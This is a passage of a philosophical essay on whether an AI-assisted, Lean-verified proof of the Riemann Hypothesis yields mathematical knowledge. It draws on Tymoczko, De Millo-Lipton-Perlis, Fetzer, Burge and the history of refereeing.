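Rubinstein also began to explain the argument in ordinary mathematical language, with help from three AI systems. The second version of his guide, dated 22 November, has 265 pages. It derives the Riemann Hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over powers of primes, together with two estimates that it proves from published theorems. It reduces the inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. A reader can therefore see how the parts are supposed to fit together, but still needs the Lean proof to know that the thirteen hypotheses hold.

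On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, along with a more readable edition of about 300,000. Rubinstein checked the short edition with six kernels, and all of them accepted it. The short edition's length is also some evidence that the original didn't exploit a kernel fault to prove False, because anyone trying to shorten such a proof could probably have cut it to a few lines.

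Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* mentions two later, longer accounts, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, both written largely with AI, and says that nobody had yet given them a full independent review. In HeadTopics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*, the mathematician Abhishek Saha expects that a readable proof could take fewer than 10,000 pages and perhaps fewer than 1,000. Many news reports say the original was 250,000 pages long, but Alpöge has said that this figure was a joke. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, as of early December, no journal had published a complete account for human readers, and that the Fields medallist James Maynard said no human yet fully understood the proof.

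The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its million-dollar prize. The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes the institute's president, Martin Bridson, as saying that the prize rules date from "a pre-AI era". According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, the rules require that the solution appear in a qualifying outlet, that at least two years pass, and that mathematicians generally accept it. Unless the institute changes its rules or counts the Lean files as a publication, it can't award the prize before December 2028. The institute's caution isn't evidence against the proof, since the same rules would delay a prize for a ten-page proof that everyone understood.

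By December 2026 many people had good reason to believe that the Riemann Hypothesis is true, but none of them had followed the proof. Philosophers call knowledge "a priori" if its justification doesn't depend on experience, and "empirical" if it does. People usually think of mathematical knowledge as a priori, but philosophers have disagreed since the 1970s about whether it still is when a computer checks the proof.

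### Tymoczko and the four-colour theorem

The dispute began with a theorem about maps. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Their proof needed a computer to check 1,936 arrangements of regions. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that this changed what mathematicians count as a proof. His argument runs roughly as follows:

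1. A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through all of it and see that the conclusion follows.
2. Nobody can survey the computer's part of the four-colour proof.
3. Mathematicians nevertheless know that the theorem is true.
4. For the computer's part, their grounds are that a machine ran a certain program and gave a certain output, and that such machines are reliable. These are matters of experience.
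5. So their knowledge of the theorem is partly empirical.

Tymoczko illustrated the fourth step with a story about mathematicians on Mars. One of them, Simon, is a genius who proves many important theorems that his colleagues can check. Later he announces results whose proofs are too long for anyone else to follow, and the others begin to accept "Simon says" as a step in their own proofs. Tymoczko thought that appealing to a computer differs from appealing to Simon because we have empirical evidence that computers are reliable.

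The philosopher Paul Teller objected in 1980 that the first step confuses a proof with our ability to check it. He argued that mathematicians want proofs to be surveyable so that they can find out whether they are proofs, and that a computer is a new way of finding out. This seems right about what a proof is. The export of Alpöge's proof either is a derivation in Lean's logic or isn't, no matter who reads it. But Tymoczko can accept this and keep his conclusion, which is about how people know that the export is such a derivation.

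Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker gave a different reply in the same year. They agreed that the four-colour proof relies on empirical assumptions about a calculating device, but argued that ordinary proofs rely on empirical assumptions too. Someone who multiplies two long numbers by hand relies on their brain working properly and on the written digits not changing. If this makes knowledge empirical, much of mathematics was empirical before computers existed. Pollack thought there does seem to be a fundamental difference, since machine-checked mathematics needs knowledge of the physical world and informal mathematics doesn't. A mathematician working through a short proof depends on their brain but needn't know anything about brains to be convinced, whereas someone who trusts nanoda's result needs some reason to think that the computer ran nanoda properly.

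In *When is a computer proof a proof?* (2023), Lawrence Paulson defends formal proofs against Tymoczko's worry. He takes three widely accepted requirements from a paper by Katia Parshina, the same three that Tymoczko used: proofs should be convincing, surveyable and formalisable. A proof in a proof assistant is certainly formalisable, because someone has already formalised it. It ought to be convincing, because machines check proofs more strictly than knowledgeable mathematicians do. Paulson admits that most formal proofs are not legible, but says that people can write legible ones.

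Alpöge's original is very far from legible, but Sernau's short edition is more likely to be readable. At one minute a line, reading it would take about 1,270 hours, or eight months of full-time work. That pace is optimistic, because many lines of Lean start automatic searches or use theorems from Mathlib, but a team could share the work. Tymoczko's second step may therefore be true of the Riemann Hypothesis only for a while.

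Paulson also discusses proofs that nobody will ever survey, such as the 200-terabyte refutation for Pythagorean triples. He thinks we have to be pragmatic and accept machines that extend human reasoning, but denies that this makes mathematics empirical. His example, three years before Alpöge's announcement, was the Riemann Hypothesis. Enormous calculations suggested that it was true, but nobody accepted them as a proof. By 2004 Xavier Gourdon had checked the first ten trillion zeros above the real axis and found them all on the critical line. Number theorists had good reason to be unimpressed, because the usual estimate for the number of primes up to $x$ is too high in every case anyone has calculated, yet J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is sometimes too low.

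The example shows that mathematicians still distinguish between evidence for a theorem and a proof of it. Gourdon's calculation covers ten trillion zeros, while a derivation covers all of the infinitely many. But running a checker is also a calculation, and it gives evidence that a derivation exists. Tymoczko could say that mathematicians have kept their old standard for what a proof is, but now learn from experience that a particular text meets it. That modest version of his conclusion seems correct for the Riemann Hypothesis in December 2026.

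### De Millo, Lipton and Perlis on the social process

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were less interested in whether mathematical knowledge is a priori than in how mathematicians come to be confident of it. Their target in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) was the idea that formal proofs could make computer programs trustworthy. We can set out their argument like this:

1. A written proof does not establish a theorem by itself, because many published proofs are wrong.
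2. Mathematicians become confident of a theorem when colleagues read the proof, explain it to one another, simplify it, and use the result in their own work without running into trouble.
3. People do this only with proofs that are interesting and short enough to pass on.
4. Formal proofs produced by machines are neither.
5. So they can't earn the confidence that ordinary proofs earn.

They supported the first step with a story about two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, whose results contradicted each other. The groups exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's. The evidence began to favour one side only when a third group produced another proof.

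The Riemann case goes against the fourth step. Within a day dozens of people had compiled the library. Some published scripts, others contributed checkers, and within a week there was a much shorter proof. This was a social process, but most participants were examining software, files and definitions. Number theorists had only started to explain the ideas to each other and use them. In HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University says that the computer is "way pickier than I am", so a proof that passes its check will very probably satisfy him too, but that he doesn't understand the result until he has done the work himself.

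The second step describes well how mathematicians become confident, but their confidence can be misplaced. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the mistake. A community's acceptance is therefore only evidence that a proof is right, and the strength of that evidence depends on what its members did before they accepted the proof. Paulson notes that Parshina's paper explains "convincing" as convincing for mathematicians, even those who can't survey the proof. He compares this to justification by faith, since on that definition a machine-checked proof becomes convincing as soon as mathematicians believe in proof assistants.

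De Millo, Lipton and Perlis make a stronger case about what a formal check leaves undone. When other people use a result, they can discover that a definition doesn't capture what they wanted, which a kernel can't detect. They also learn which ideas are worth having. The mathematician Eugenia Cheng, quoted in The Week, doesn't think the AI-generated proof is mathematics at all, and compares it to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest in the name of mountaineering. Her comparison is about what mathematicians value, and gives no reason to doubt that the proof is correct.

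### Fetzer on programs and physical runs

The philosopher James Fetzer agreed with De Millo, Lipton and Perlis that formal proofs can't guarantee how programs behave, but thought that they had given the wrong reason. In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) he argued that no amount of social processing would help:

1. A proof about a program concerns an abstract object, the program as it would run on an ideal machine that follows its instructions.
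2. When someone runs the program, a physical machine does something at a particular time and place.
3. What a physical machine will do never follows from statements about abstract objects alone. It also takes premises about that machine, and only experience can support them.
4. So no proof about a program can guarantee what happens when it runs.

Fetzer's article provoked angry letters from computer scientists, some of whom said that nobody working on verification had ever believed otherwise. The logician Jon Barwise replied in 1989 that Fetzer had described the gap between any mathematical model and the thing it models. Engineers don't conclude from this gap that calculation is useless.

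Fetzer's argument is sound, and it applies to con-leche and con-ron. The proofs about these programs establish that, as mathematical objects, they cannot accept a false proof, but not that the computer at MIT ran con-leche correctly for three minutes. If a memory cell had failed at the wrong moment, the computer could have printed an acceptance that a correct run of the program would not have printed.

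The argument supports a much weaker conclusion than a general distrust of verified programs. A proof about con-leche rules out mistakes in the program's logic, insofar as the proof is right. Physical faults remain possible, but a second run on a different computer would almost certainly expose them. Before the proof, an observer who saw con-leche accept the export a hundred times would still have had to wonder whether it had made the same logical mistake each time.

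Fetzer's argument about computers also applies to people. Suppose logicians proved that anyone who follows a certain procedure with pencil and paper will never accept a false proof. Their result wouldn't establish that a particular person had followed the procedure on a given occasion.

### Burge on taking a computer's word

Tymoczko took it for granted that relying on a computer makes a person's knowledge empirical. The philosopher Tyler Burge questioned this in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998). He started from the way people learn from one another. When a colleague tells a mathematician that a lemma is true, the mathematician normally accepts it without first collecting evidence that the colleague is reliable. In outline, Burge argued:

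1. People are entitled to accept what someone presents to them as true, if they understand it and have no stronger reason to doubt it. An intelligible message is a sign of a rational source, and reason is a guide to truth.
2. This entitlement doesn't draw its force from experience. The hearer needs ears to receive the message, but hearing it isn't their reason for believing it.
3. A computer's output can also be an intelligible message with reasoning behind it, even if the reasoning is that of the people who built and programmed the machine.
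4. So a person who accepts a theorem from a computer can be justified in a way that is still a priori.

The second step is the most controversial. Burge supported it by comparing perception with memory. Someone near the end of a long proof relies on having established the earlier lines. If their memory of doing so were an extra premise ("I remember checking line 12"), every long proof would depend on a fact about the person's past, and nobody could know its conclusion a priori. Burge thought memory just keeps the earlier lines and their justification available. He held that understanding another person's words can likewise make that person's claims and their justification available to the listener.

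David Christensen and Hilary Kornblith objected to an earlier version of the argument in 1997. They thought the comparison works just as well in the other direction. If we notice how much our trust in a speaker depends on what we have learned about speakers, we may conclude that testimony is empirical, and then that memory in long proofs is too.

For the Riemann Hypothesis, the clause about stronger reasons to doubt matters most. There were plenty of such reasons on 20 November. People had published many false proofs of the hypothesis, a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture had passed two checkers in July, and Anthropic was listing its shares on the stock market that week. Burge's entitlement would therefore not have covered anyone who simply took Alpöge's or Claude's word. The checks removed most of these reasons for doubt. A follower of Burge can say that this is all the checks did,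 and that the entitlement to accept the result afterwards is still a priori. Christensen and Kornblith would presumably answer that the checks are the whole reason for believing the result.

It is hard to see what could settle this dispute, but an observer doesn't need to settle it, because both sides would ask for the same checks before believing the result. They disagree about how to classify the justification afterwards. When a mathematician takes a colleague's word for a lemma, the colleague has usually followed a proof, and the mathematician inherits that justification. No person had followed this proof, so any a priori justification must come from Claude's reasoning or from the derivation as the checkers process it. Whether there is any therefore depends on whether machines can infer, or at least preserve the results of inference by the people who designed them.

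### Referees and memory

Even before computers, most mathematicians believed most theorems without having followed the proofs. They relied on referees, experts who read a paper for a journal before publication. Referees often have to choose which parts to check closely, and there are some proofs they can't fully check. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. The proof combined a long text with computer calculations. A panel of twelve referees worked on it for several years, then reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify all of it. Hales and a large team responded with a formal proof, which they finished in 2014.

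Authors can be unsure of their own proofs too. Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, asked for a formal check of one of his theorems because he had "some small lingering doubts" about the proof (Lean, 2026). A team led by Johan Commelin found only minor things to correct, and verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it.

Human mathematics also has proofs that no single person has followed from beginning to end. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra, takes up many thousands of pages in hundreds of articles. The project's leaders declared it finished in the early 1980s, but one part was missing until Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith supplied it in 2004, in more than 1,200 pages.

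A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University announced that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft of a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis without any AI assistance. Understanding AI reported about a week later that mathematicians were still working through it. If referees accept it, outsiders will have to trust the referees' skill and attention, and repeating the check will take months. By contrast, anyone who doubts Sutherland's result can repeat the con-leche run in minutes, once they have the export and a suitable computer. But if Masullo's proof is right, referees who finish the draft will be able to explain why the hypothesis is true.

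Relying on memory involves no one else, but it isn't clearly more secure than relying on referees or machines. A mathematician on page 50 of a proof usually can't recall the details of page 10, and remembers only having been satisfied with it. This is much like the position of the program that restarts and finds a note saying that a proof exists. Descartes recommended going through the steps of a long argument repeatedly, faster and faster, until one needs almost no memory to follow it. That may work for a proof of one page. For longer proofs people keep notes, and then they rely on paper, handwriting and eyesight.

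A checker has one advantage over a mathematician. A mathematician who misremembers page 10 may not notice the error while reading the rest of the proof, and people often don't go back to look because it takes effort. A checker records every accepted line in the same form, and a different checker can go through all the lines again.

### Premise (5) and the Riemann Hypothesis

Premise (5) of the central argument was that a check resting on something unverified does not count as verification. By that standard nobody has verified the Riemann Hypothesis, because the checks rest on the consistency of set theory, physical computers, experts' reading of a definition, and the reasoning of everyone who interprets the results. By the same standard, nobody has verified the classification of finite simple groups or Kepler's conjecture, even with Hales's formal proof of the latter. Nor does a mathematician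 who reads a 50-page proof alone verify it, because by the last page they are relying on an unverified memory of the first 49. Even someone who takes in a five-line proof at a glance relies on their own unverified judgment that each line follows.

So the premise gives nobody a reason to accept proofs checked by people while rejecting the certification of 21 November.

The boiler inspector was wrong to rely on a gauge that could have been calibrated but wasn't. Believing the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November because the files compiled on one computer would have been a similar mistake.

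A sandbox keeps the code under test from interfering with the program that tests it. Rubinstein ran Comparator on the shortened proof without a sandbox because his university's computers didn't allow it, as he said on his page. Sutherland had already run the same check with the sandbox and got the same result.
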